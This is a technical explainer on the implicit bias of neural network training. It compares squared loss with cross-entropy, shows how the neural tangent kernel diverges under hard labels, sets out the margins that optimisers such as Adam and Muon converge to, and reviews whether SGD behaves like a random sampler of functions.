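A linearised network ends at the same function under any two losses whose only minimum is at the targets. This result does not cover cross-entropy with hard labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1, because no finite scores minimise the loss. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores up and never converges to the interpolator reached with squared loss. The two losses can still lead to the same predicted classes, because multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive number does not change its predictions.

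### Why the scores keep growing

With two classes and labels $y=\pm1$, cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where $s=y\,f(x)$ is the score in favour of the correct class. Its slope is $-1/(1+e^{s})$, which is negative at every finite $s$. Suppose a linear model has a weight vector $w_*$ that classifies every training example correctly. A small step along $w_*$ raises every $s$ and lowers every example's loss, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) use this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* to prove that gradient descent with a small enough step drives the loss to zero and the length of the weight vector to infinity.

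If the kernel matrix is invertible, some weight vector fits the targets $\pm1$ exactly. That vector also classifies every example correctly, so a vector like $w_*$ exists.

In the running example, the two training inputs have a kernel value of 0.5 with each other, and 0.8 and 0.6 with the new input $x$. With labels $(1,-1)$ and a zero initial function, gradient flow on the summed logistic loss gives the training inputs scores of $s$ and $-s$, where $s+e^s=1+t/2$, and the output at $x$ is $0.4s$. At time 1,000, $s$ is 6.2 and the output at $x$ is 2.5. At time 1,000,000, they are 13.1 and 5.2. Under squared loss, the output at $x$ converges to 0.40. Both losses put $x$ in the positive class, but the logistic function turns a score of 5.2 into a probability of 0.995 and a score of 0.40 into one of 0.60.

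### The direction of the weights

Although the weights never stop growing, their direction converges. Soudry and colleagues show that, for a linear model,

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

The vector $\hat w$ points in the direction of the max-margin classifier. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$, so $\hat w\log t$ eventually dominates.

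The margin matters because the slope of the logistic loss is close to $-e^{-s}$ when the score $s$ is large. An example with a score of 10 therefore affects the weights about 148 times as strongly as one with a score of 15. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest scores still have much influence. These are the support vectors, and $\hat w$ is a combination of them alone.

The initial weights affect only $\rho(t)$, so their influence on the direction fades. In a linearised network, the initial function adds a fixed offset to each training score. For large scores, this offset has the same effect as a fixed positive weight on the example, and Zhai and colleagues prove that such weights do not change the final direction in a linear model. Training with squared loss, by contrast, keeps the part of the initial function that the training data do not determine. The two losses should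 therefore predict the same classes everywhere only if the initial function is zero or very small.

The direction also converges slowly. According to Soudry and colleagues, the loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance to the max-margin direction falls only like $1/\log t$. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The limit may therefore poorly describe a classifier after an ordinary training run.

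### When the two losses agree on every class

A linear model that starts from zero ends, under squared loss, at $w=\sum_i a_ix_i$ with $a=K^{-1}y$, where $K$ is the kernel matrix of the training inputs. The max-margin solution $\hat w$ has the same form, but its coefficients solve

$$\max_a\; y^\top a-\tfrac12a^\top Ka\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_ia_i\ge0\ \text{ for all } i.$$

Without the constraints, the maximum is at $Ka=y$, which is the squared-loss solution. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020) show in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* that if every entry of $K^{-1}y$ has the same sign as its label, the constraints don't change the maximum, so the max-margin classifier and the minimum-norm interpolator are the same function. Every training example is then a support vector, which is called support vector proliferation.

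The sign condition reflects a difference in how the losses treat high scores. Logistic loss only pushes a score towards its label, while squared loss also pushes it back once it passes the target. If that push is strong enough, the example's coefficient ends up with the wrong sign. In the running example, $K^{-1}y=(2,-2)$ has the same signs as the labels $(1,-1)$, so the two losses lead to the same classes at every input.

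An equivalent test leaves out one example at a time, fits the minimum-norm interpolator to all the others, and checks that the omitted example's score, multiplied by its label, is below 1. If that product is above 1, squared loss has to pull it down. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) restates the test for general kernels.

### A case where they disagree

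Suppose the model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, which has no bias, is trained on two inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$, both labelled $+1$. The max-margin classifier uses the shortest weights that give both inputs a score of at least 1. These weights are $(1,0)$, and they give scores of 1 and 3. The interpolator must give both inputs a score of exactly 1, so its weights are $(1,-2)$. At the new input $(1,1)$, the max-margin classifier gives $+1$ and the interpolator gives $-1$.

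The sign condition detects the conflict:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}y=\begin{pmatrix}7\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second coefficient is negative although its label is positive. The leave-one-out test fails at the same example, because the interpolator fitted to $(1,0)$ alone gives $(3,1)$ a score of 3. The two weight vectors are 63 degrees apart, so the classifiers disagree on 35% of new inputs if those inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction.

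The disagreement takes time to appear. Under gradient flow from zero on the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, the squared-loss model also gives $(1,1)$ a positive score until about time 4.2. It corrects the second example's excess score only later.

Adding a bias term changes where the two solutions disagree, but they still disagree. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent treats a bias $b$ as one more weight, so its size counts towards the norm. The max-margin solution then has weights $(\tfrac12,0)$ and $b=\tfrac12$, while the interpolator has weights $(\tfrac16,-\tfrac13)$ and $b=\tfrac56$. Both now give $(1,1)$ a positive score, but only the max-margin solution gives $(1,4)$ one.

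### How much over-parameterisation is enough

In high dimensions, independent random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the other examples predict a score close to zero for an omitted one and the sign condition tends to hold. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, prove this for $n$ examples with $d$ independent Gaussian features of equal variance. For any fixed set of labels, if

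$$d>10\,n\ln n+n-1,$$

every example is a support vector with probability at least $1-2/n$. For 1,000 examples, the formula requires about 70,000 features.

The true threshold is lower. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) proves that the number of features must grow faster than the number of examples, and finds a sharp transition for Gaussian features near $2n\ln n$, or about 13,800 features for 1,000 examples. Most examples are already support vectors well below the transition. A formula by Buhot and Gordon, which Hsu and colleagues cite, implies that about 99.8% are support vectors when there are ten features per example.

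Equal variances are the most favourable case. When a few features vary much more than the rest, the relevant quantity is an effective dimension, such as the total variance divided by the largest single variance. For a million features of variance 1, this ratio is a million. Raising the variance of one feature to 1,000 cuts it to about 1,000. Hsu and colleagues' sufficient condition requires this ratio to be well above $n\log n$, so the number of weights alone is a poor guide to whether a network meets it.

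A neural network's features, the gradients of its output with respect to its weights, all depend on the same input, so they are far from independent. Kaushik and colleagues extend the result to structured features such as sines and cosines of a single variable. Their theorem assumes that a limited number of strong features determine the probability of each label, and that a long tail of weak features absorbs the label noise. One family of such models has $n^r$ strong features and many equally weak ones. In this family, every example becomes a support vector as $n$ grows if $r$ is below 2/3, the total number of features exceeds $n^3$ by a growing factor, and the weak features account for enough of the variance.

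In a small experiment, Muthukumar and colleagues fitted 32 evenly spaced points, with 10% of the labels flipped, using 16,384 sines and cosines. The $k$-th feature had variance $1/k^m$. The max-margin classifier and the interpolator coincided when $m$ was below 2 but not when the variances fell off faster. This does not show whether the two coincide for the NTK of an image classifier, but anyone with the kernel matrix can check by computing $K^{-1}y$ and looking at the signs of its entries.

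Lai and Muthukumar show that, with more than two classes, the cross-entropy direction matches the minimum-norm interpolator of centred labels exactly when each entry of $K^{-1}c_k$ has the same sign as the corresponding entry of $c_k$, for every class $k$. For $C$ classes, the entries of $c_k$ are $(C-1)/C$ for examples of class $k$ and $-1/C$ for the others, or 0.9 and −0.1 with ten classes.

### Approximate agreement for other losses

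The sign condition applies to losses with an exponential tail, such as logistic loss. For a loss that falls more slowly, such as $s^{-\alpha}$, Lai and Muthukumar prove that the direction exactly matches the interpolator only if the label vector $y$ is an eigenvector of $K$. Random data almost never satisfy this condition, but the running example does because $K(1,-1)^\top=0.5\,(1,-1)^\top$.

Approximate agreement is much easier to obtain. Let $\bar w$ be the limiting direction under any loss in a broad convex family, and $w_{\mathrm{MN}}$ the minimum-norm interpolator. If $K$ is within a third of a multiple $\alpha I$ of the identity matrix in relative terms, then

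$$\left\|\frac{\bar w}{\|\bar w\|}-\frac{w_{\mathrm{MN}}}{\|w_{\mathrm{MN}}\|}\right\|\le C\,\frac{\|Ky-\alpha y\|}{\alpha\|y\|},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the data. For independent features of equal variance, the right-hand side is of order $\sqrt{n/d}$. Having many more features than examples is therefore enough, without the extra factor of $\log n$.

Two classifiers whose weight vectors point in nearly the same direction can still disagree on inputs close to their boundaries. If new inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the disagreement rate is the angle between the weight vectors divided by $\pi$, so an angle of 0.1 radians gives a rate of 3.2%. If the bound is tight, making this angle ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many features per example.

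All these results concern linear models. They describe a neural network only while it behaves like its linearised version, and training with cross-entropy eventually makes the two diverge.

### Cross-entropy and the changing kernel

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, study fully connected and residual ReLU networks that train forever on cross-entropy with hard labels and no penalty. Let $K_t$ be the network's kernel at time $t$, $\Theta$ the infinite-width kernel, and $\lambda_0$ the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta$ on the $n$ training inputs. They prove that some pair of inputs satisfies

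$$\sup_{t\ge0}\big|K_t(x,x')-\Theta(x,x')\big|\ge\frac{\lambda_0}{2n^2}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain the width, so widening the network cannot make the gap vanish over all training times.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the kernel stayed close to $\Theta$ throughout training. Its smallest eigenvalue on the training inputs would then stay above some positive constant $c$.
2. Let $u_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class on example $i$. The loss would fall at a rate of at least $c\sum_iu_i^2$, which forces every $u_i$ to zero and every training score to infinity.
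3. Infinite scores require some weights to grow without limit, and the gradients grow with them. In a network with one hidden layer, for instance, the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the output weight above it, and the gradient for an output weight is proportional to the hidden neuron's value.
4. The kernel is an inner product of gradients, so it would grow without limit too. This contradicts the assumption that it stayed close to $\Theta$.

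Zhai and colleagues had already explained that they could not extend their unpenalised classification results from linear models to wide networks because the gradient grows.

The bound is weak. It is 0.06 in the running example, and the factor $n^2$ makes it tiny for realistic training sets. It shows that the kernel cannot stay constant forever, but not that it changes much. Yu and colleagues' experiments show visible change. They trained a network of width 2,000 on six points around a circle with alternating labels, and a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd from even MNIST digits. Both kernels kept moving away from their initial values, over 10,000 passes through the data for the circle and 100,000 for the digits. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the kernel grows to infinity.

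They conclude that NTK theory does not apply to classification, which goes further than the theorem. The result fixes the width and lets the training time go to infinity. If one instead fixes the training time and lets the width go to infinity, the kernel does stay close to its initial value. The growth rates suggest how the two limits fit together. In the linearised network, the weights move a distance of about $(\log t)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the max-margin classifier's smallest training score when its weights have length 1. The kernel of a network of width $m$ should then change by roughly

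$$\frac{\log t}{\gamma\sqrt m}.$$

This rough estimate goes to zero as width increases at any fixed training time, but it grows with training time if the width is fixed. A wide network can therefore stay close to its linearised version for a long time before diverging from it, especially if the classes are well separated.

### How a penalty or softer labels restore the kernel regime

Plenk and colleagues' approximation theorem bounds the gap between a network and its linearised version at all training times. It covers cross-entropy in two cases. In the first, the objective includes the penalty $\tfrac\beta2\|w-w_0\|^2$ on the distance from the initial weights, and the labels can be hard. In the second, there is no penalty, but the labels give every class a positive probability, as in label smoothing.

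The penalty limits how far the weights can move. The curvature of the penalised objective has three parts: the network's own curvature, which may be negative but shrinks with width roughly as $1/\sqrt m$; the curvature of the loss, which is never negative because the loss is convex in the scores; and $\beta$ from the penalty. In a wide enough network, the total is at least $\beta/2$ in every direction. The gradient then decays exponentially, and Plenk and colleagues show that the weights stay within a distance proportional to $1/\beta$ of their starting point. Halving $\beta$ doubles this distance, so a weaker penalty needs a wider network.

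Smoothed labels work by giving the loss a minimum at a finite score, and the loss pushes any higher score back down. This protection is limited because the proof needs a lower bound on how steeply the loss falls towards its minimum, and the smaller that bound, the wider the network has to be. The bound is proportional to $e^{-K_0/p}$, where $K_0$ bounds the initial total loss and $p$ is the smallest label probability. With $K_0=1$, reducing $p$ from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks $e^{-K_0/p}$ from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $4\times10^{-44}$.

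Plenk and colleagues tested both remedies on the odd-or-even MNIST task that Yu and colleagues used. The kernel diverged again with hard labels and no penalty. It converged with smoothed labels, but only after changing noticeably. It stayed almost constant with a penalty of $\beta=0.01$, even in a fairly narrow network.

Ordinary weight decay does not have this effect. Plenk and colleagues cite a result by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that, under gradient flow, weight decay eventually shrinks an infinitely wide network's output to zero at every input.

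The 2025 and 2026 theorems are compatible because they concern different objectives. Yu and colleagues' proof depends on scores that grow without bound, and both remedies keep them finite.

### What this implies for closeness to squared loss

A network trained with squared loss and one trained with cross-entropy learn nearly the same function only if their outputs on the training data end up nearly the same, even when both networks start from the same weights and stay in the kernel regime.

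With smoothed labels, squared loss and cross-entropy can lead to the same function in the kernel regime, including the part that remains from the initial weights. With two classes, this happens when the labels give the correct class a probability of $e/(1+e)$, or about 0.731, because cross-entropy is then smallest at scores of exactly $\pm1$, the usual targets for squared loss. With any other amount of smoothing, the predicted classes still match if the initial function is zero, but the scores may differ.

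With hard labels and a penalty, agreement depends on the data. The two-input case with no bias makes this concrete. Suppose both losses carry the same penalty $\tfrac\beta2\|w\|^2$ and training starts from zero. The scores at $(1,1)$ are:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | −0.24 | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | −0.86 | 3.37 |

Cross-entropy gives a positive score for every $\beta$ because both coefficients and the kernel values between $(1,1)$ and the training inputs are positive. At the minimum, each example's coefficient is $1/\beta$ times the probability of the wrong class. Squared loss gives a negative score when $\beta$ is below 0.2. By the theorem of Plenk and colleagues, a wide network with this kernel would reproduce both columns of the table, so a constant kernel does not remove the disagreement here.

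Soudry and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Rosset and colleagues, that the direction of the penalised cross-entropy solution approaches the max-margin direction as the penalty shrinks towards zero. For a very wide network with a weak penalty and a zero initial function, cross-entropy and squared loss therefore agree on every class under the same sign condition on $K^{-1}y$ as before. Without a penalty and with hard labels, this reasoning applies only while the network stays close to its linearised version. Once the kernel has changed substantially, we cannot tell from either theorem how far the network is from one trained with squared loss.

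### Comparisons of accuracy

Well before these proofs, researchers had found in experiments that the choice between the two losses makes little difference to accuracy. In 2002, Rifkin compared support vector machines, which maximise the margin, with classifiers trained on a penalised squared loss, and judged that they performed essentially equally well across a wide range of problems. In 2020, Hui and Belkin compared squared loss with cross-entropy, using modern neural networks and datasets from several fields. Muthukumar and colleagues report that the results were generally close, and that squared loss did better on most of the classification tasks. Kaushik and colleagues cite further studies of kernel machines and deep networks in which the two losses performed comparably.

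Kaushik and colleagues see support vector proliferation as theoretical backing for these findings. This explanation is possible, but the experiments do not test it. The reported results include each network's accuracy, but not how often two networks gave the same answer. Because both losses reward correct answers, two networks could reach similar accuracy even if their functions agree no more than the task requires.

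Networks with the same accuracy can also differ in the size of their scores. Muthukumar and colleagues identify high-dimensional linear models in which the minimum-norm interpolator classifies new inputs almost perfectly, yet the corresponding interpolator of real-valued targets predicts their values no better than a constant zero. Training shrinks the useful part of the function almost to zero but preserves its sign. A test of whether squared loss and cross-entropy lead to similar functions would therefore have to compare the networks' predicted classes on each input and their scores after rescaling, using the differences between seeds under a single loss as a baseline.

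## How the optimiser affects which function is found

The argument that the objective doesn't affect the final function assumes training by gradient descent, which moves a linearised network's weights only within the span of the training gradients. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can move the weights outside that span, so changing the optimiser can change the final function even if the loss, initial weights and fitted outputs are the same.

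### Adaptive optimisers and their kernels

An adaptive optimiser multiplies the gradient by a matrix $D_t$ before each step:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta D_t\nabla L(w_t).$$

Plain gradient descent is the case where $D_t$ is the identity matrix. AdaGrad, an early adaptive method, divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Weights with large gradients therefore move less, relative to the others, than they would under gradient descent.

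Let $\phi(x)$ be the row of gradients $\nabla_wf(x;w_0)$, which serve as the features of the linearised network. If $D_t$ stays close to a fixed matrix $D$, the weights move within the span of the vectors $D\phi(x_i)^\top$ instead of the span of the gradients themselves. Nonnenmacher and colleagues derive the final function for wide networks trained with squared loss. When $D_t$ changes only by an overall factor, it is

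$$f(x)=\phi(x)D\phi(X)^\top\big(\phi(X)D\phi(X)^\top\big)^{-1}y,$$

plus a term left over from initialisation and an error of order $1/\sqrt m$. This is the minimum-norm interpolator for the kernel $K_D(x,x')=\phi(x)D\phi(x')^\top$. It fits every training target exactly, so the training loss gives no sign that the kernel has changed. With a suitable $D$, an adaptive method can reach any interpolator that is linear in the features.

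For example, suppose a linear model has two weights, both initially zero, and one training point with features $(2,1)$ and target 1. Every gradient is a multiple of $(2,1)$, so gradient descent moves in that direction and stops at $(0.4,0.2)$. Under AdaGrad, the first weight's gradient and the number that divides it are both always twice the second's, so the two weights take equal steps and stop at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. For a new input with features $(-1,1.5)$, gradient descent predicts $-0.10$ and AdaGrad predicts $+0.17$, so the two models put it in different classes.

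With a single training point, changing the loss changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so AdaGrad would also reach $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ under a fourth-power loss. With several points, the loss affects how much each one contributes to the gradient, and therefore affects $D$. A simplified adaptive method makes this easy to calculate. It divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's first gradient and never updates the divisor. Suppose the training inputs have features $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, the targets are 2 and 1, and the weights start at zero:

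| Final weights | Squared loss | Fourth-power loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $(1,\,0,\,1)$ | $(1,\,0,\,1)$ |
| Steps divided by the first gradient | $(1.17,\,0.17,\,0.83)$ | $(1.06,\,0.06,\,0.94)$ |

All four models fit both targets exactly. Gradient descent reaches the same weights under both losses, but the adaptive method does not. The model trained with the adaptive method predicts 0.83 at an input with features $(0,0,1)$ under squared loss and 0.94 under the fourth-power loss. With an adaptive optimiser, the learned function can therefore depend on the objective, even in a linear model that trains to zero loss.

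The general formula of Nonnenmacher and colleagues also contains a term that depends on how $D_t$ changed during training, which batch size affects. If $D_t$ is constant, as under plain gradient descent, batch size hardly matters. If $D_t$ varies, full-batch and mini-batch training can produce different functions, although the difference should shrink in wider networks because $D_t$ should vary less.

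Nonnenmacher and colleagues tested the effect of the optimiser on the small MNIST task they had used to study initialisation. At equally low training error, networks trained with AdaGrad or Adam had clearly different test errors from those trained with gradient descent. AdaGrad's test error also varied with batch size, while plain SGD's hardly did. The gap between optimisers was comparable for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. Networks with different average test errors must compute different functions, but these experiments do not measure how much the functions differ.

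### Each optimiser has its own margin

Under cross-entropy with hard labels, the optimiser determines the direction in which a linear classifier's weights grow. Gradient descent leads to the classifier with the largest margin for a fixed $\ell_2$ norm (Euclidean length). When Adam uses the full training set at every step, it maximises the margin for a fixed $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest absolute value of any weight), according to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025).

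Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It replaces the proposed update with a matrix that has the same singular vectors but equal singular values, so the update is equally large in every direction it covers. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Fan and colleagues that Muon, if it computes this replacement exactly, maximises the margin for a fixed spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

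Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analyse a whole family of methods at once. Mirror flow follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\big(\nabla^2R(w)\big)^{-1}\nabla L(w),$$

where $R$ is a strictly convex function of the weights, called the mirror potential. With $R=\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, this is ordinary gradient flow. Otherwise the size of a weight's step depends on the current weights, whereas in AdaGrad it depends on past gradients. The shape of $R$ at very large weights determines the norm in the margin. A potential called hyperbolic entropy leads to the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights. A potential that grows like $\sum_i|w_i|^p$ leads to the $\ell_p$ norm.

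The training point with features $(2,1)$ is enough to separate these methods. The table gives each limiting direction, scaled so that the training score is 1:

| Method | Norm | Weights | Score at $(-1,1.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror flow, hyperbolic entropy | $\ell_1$ | $(0.50,\,0)$ | $-0.50$ |
| Gradient descent | $\ell_2$ | $(0.40,\,0.20)$ | $-0.10$ |
| Mirror flow, $p=3$ | $\ell_3$ | $(0.37,\,0.26)$ | $+0.02$ |
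| Full-batch Adam | $\ell_\infty$ | $(0.33,\,0.33)$ | $+0.17$ |

The $\ell_1$ solution uses only the stronger feature, while the $\ell_\infty$ solution uses both equally. Muon would find the same solution as gradient descent here, because the spectral norm of a single-row matrix is its Euclidean length.

Similar results hold for some nonlinear networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$, as in a ReLU network without biases. Jacobs and Montúfar prove that if a homogeneous network separates its training data, mirror flow converges in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, though this point may not have the largest margin overall. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the $\ell_\infty$ result for Adam and the spectral result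 for Muon to smooth homogeneous networks. It assumes a decaying learning rate and, for Adam, omits the small constant that prevents division by zero. These theorems do not require a constant kernel, so the optimiser can affect the final function outside the kernel regime too.

The mirror potential can also affect the hidden layers. In a two-layer network trained to imitate another network, Jacobs and Montúfar found that hyperbolic entropy concentrated the large weights in a few neurons, while the potential with $p=3$ kept many neurons active.

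A real training run can stay far from these limits because convergence can be extremely slow. The hyperbolic entropy method, for example, multiplies each weight's step by $\sqrt{w^2+\lambda}$, where $w$ is the weight and $\lambda$ is a chosen constant. This factor is almost the same for all weights until they grow well beyond $\sqrt\lambda$, so the method initially behaves like gradient descent. Jacobs and Montúfar show that different values of $\lambda$ lead to the same limiting margin, but some take exponentially longer to reach it.

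Batch size can also change the limit itself. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* reports that, on 10 random training points in 50 dimensions, full-batch Adam converged to the $\ell_\infty$ direction, but Adam with one example per step ended closer to the $\ell_2$ direction of gradient descent. For one structured family of datasets, the paper proves that one-example Adam converges exactly to the $\ell_2$ solution. SGD has the same limit at every batch size. This matches the pattern under squared loss, where batch size matters only if the optimiser is adaptive. In ordinary mini-batch training, Adam and SGD may therefore end up closer together than the full-batch theory predicts.

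### Optimisers as random samplers

The theorems show that the optimiser can affect which function is found, but not how large the effect is for typical networks and inputs. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) argues that the effect is relatively small. It attributes most of the preference for particular functions to the map from weights to functions. Some functions occupy a vastly larger share of weight space than others, so almost any reasonable search is likely to find them.

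They test this by comparing two probabilities. Both refer to a function $f$ that fits the training set $S$:

- $P_B(f|S)$ is the probability that a network with random weights computes $f$, given that it fits $S$. One could estimate it by drawing weights at random and discarding every network that makes a training error.
- $P_{\mathrm{OPT}}(f|S)$ is the probability that a given optimiser, starting from random weights, ends at $f$. Training normally stops after the first pass in which the network classifies every training example correctly.

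Mingard and colleagues make the functions countable by using two-class problems and identifying each function with its predicted classes on a small test set, usually of 100 inputs. A test set of that size still allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, functions. They estimate $P_{\mathrm{OPT}}$ from between 10,000 and a million training runs. They approximate $P_B$ with a Gaussian process because random weights would almost never fit the training data. The Gaussian process is the distribution of functions that random weights produce in an infinitely wide network, and they condition it on the training labels.

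In the main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons was trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. Using squared loss, Mingard and colleagues drew a million functions from SGD training and a million from a Gaussian process. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each distribution, and the probabilities of a given function under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian-process samples.

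High accuracy explains part of this agreement, since it rules out almost all of the $10^{30}$ functions. But there are 4,950 ways to make two errors on 100 images, so two accurate procedures need not favour the same few dozen functions. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent across runs. A function's probability is therefore roughly the product of one probability per image, and agreement between $P_B$ and $P_{\mathrm{OPT}}$ mainly shows that both procedures are more likely to misclassify the same images.

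The pattern held for the adaptive optimisers AdaGrad, Adam, RMSprop and Adadelta, and for both squared loss and cross-entropy. It also appeared in convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and more weakly in a recurrent network that classified film reviews. The correlation was usually weaker under cross-entropy, but this may be because estimating $P_B$ for that loss requires a further approximation.

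Adam and AdaGrad produced very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. With Adam and cross-entropy, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, which is a large effect for an engineer. Mingard and colleagues call the differences between optimisers and batch sizes second-order effects, which is reasonable when compared with probabilities that vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude.

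Mingard and colleagues also compared SGD with the NTK, a theory of very wide networks. Only 65.8% of a million SGD runs found a function that appeared in ten million samples from the NTK's distribution, so SGD often found functions that are very unlikely under the theory. They suspect this is because the theory is based on an infinitely small learning rate.

The result is limited to small test sets because doubling the number of test inputs roughly squares the number of runs required. It also depends on clean labels. When 20% of the training images were randomly relabelled, the average test error was 5.8% for random sampling and 13.4% for the optimiser. The functions found by both methods then made up 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the training runs.

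Perfect agreement would mean that changing the optimiser alters the function no more, on average, than changing the seed. Two training runs could still produce different functions. The theorem about adaptive optimisers instead concerns real-valued outputs from the same initial weights. Two optimisers could differ in those outputs even if their predicted classes have nearly the same distribution over many seeds.

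### Whether Gaussian processes describe trained networks

Contributors to the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two sites used by AI safety researchers, disagree about how far these results extend. The post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that hidden neurons do not adapt to the task in a Gaussian-process model, whereas in real networks they often do. It accepts that such models match SGD on simple tasks but predicts that they will not on harder ones. In the comments, its author cites a study in which the accuracy gap between trained networks and their NTK solutions was 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet.

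In the comments on another post, *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks*, one of the paper's authors replies that the Gaussian process is only used to measure how much of the weight space each function occupies. On this view, adapting the hidden neurons lets a narrow network express the required function, but does not change which functions training is likely to find. The critic answers that SGD may build a single neuron that detects cars, while a random network would imitate one by combining a huge number of unrelated features, which would probably generalise worse. Neither side had evidence from large networks, and the paper's author calls random sampling at scale a sensible null hypothesis, not an established fact.

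According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, the idea that solutions that generalise well occupy more of the weight space. They drew random weights until a network reached a low training loss, and found that on very simple tasks such networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

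Whether the volume hypothesis holds seems to depend on the shape of the network and the amount of data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, in a simple theoretical setting, that the hypothesis fails when a network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates how training and test accuracy are distributed over the weight space of binary networks, whose weights can take only two values. It finds that the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This fits Mingard and colleagues' finding that $P_B$ and $P_{\mathrm{OPT}}$ matched more closely with 20,000 training images than with 1,000.

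### Comparing networks trained with different optimisers

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they find, not just for speed. In one demonstration, a small network learned three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. The runs started from identical initial weights and used SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) or Shampoo, which also takes into account how the gradients of different weights vary together. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their hidden representations occupied fewer dimensions.

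Pascanu and colleagues also suggest multiplying each weight's step by $|w|^\beta$, with $\beta>0$, so that small weights stay small and the network becomes sparse. With $\beta=1$, this is the limit of the hyperbolic entropy method as $\lambda$ goes to zero, so the mirror-flow theorem supports the idea for homogeneous networks. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to proposed methods. Learning several tasks in turn also gives the optimiser more opportunity to affect which function is found than training once on a fixed dataset does.

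Testing only on ordinary inputs can also hide differences. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes networks trained on images that contain both a digit and an extra pixel that indicates the label. SGD, Adam and Muon all reached almost perfect peak accuracy on images with only the digit. On images where the pixel and the digit indicated different labels, SGD followed the digit more often than Adam or Muon when the pixel was faint, but its accuracy fell more than theirs as the pixel became brighter. No optimiser consistently relied on the pixel the least.

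Comparing weights is a less useful way to tell whether optimisers find different functions. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained small MNIST networks with SGD and with a method that also uses an estimate of the loss's curvature. With early stopping, the two methods reached similar test losses, but the curvature-based solutions were further apart in weight space than the SGD solutions and had higher loss barriers between them. This does not show that the networks' predictions differed.

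The most direct comparison of functions comes from finance. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained four kinds of network to forecast how much the prices of large US shares would fluctuate the next day. They used SGD, Adam and Muon, with 13 runs for each combination, and compared predictions on 564,795 test observations. The table gives the average root mean squared distance between the predictions of two runs, in standardised units:

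| Network | Adam and Adam | Muon and Muon | Adam and Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.054 |
| Convolutional | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.069 |
| Transformer | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.055 |

For the first three networks, switching between Adam and Muon changed the predictions more than rerunning either one. For the transformer, the distance between Adam and Muon predictions was not clearly greater than the larger of the two baselines, which are the distances between reruns with the same optimiser. Subtracting the seed baseline, using the squares of these average distances as an approximation, gives a distance between the average Adam function and the average Muon function of about 0.045 for the fully connected network and 0.025 for the transformer.

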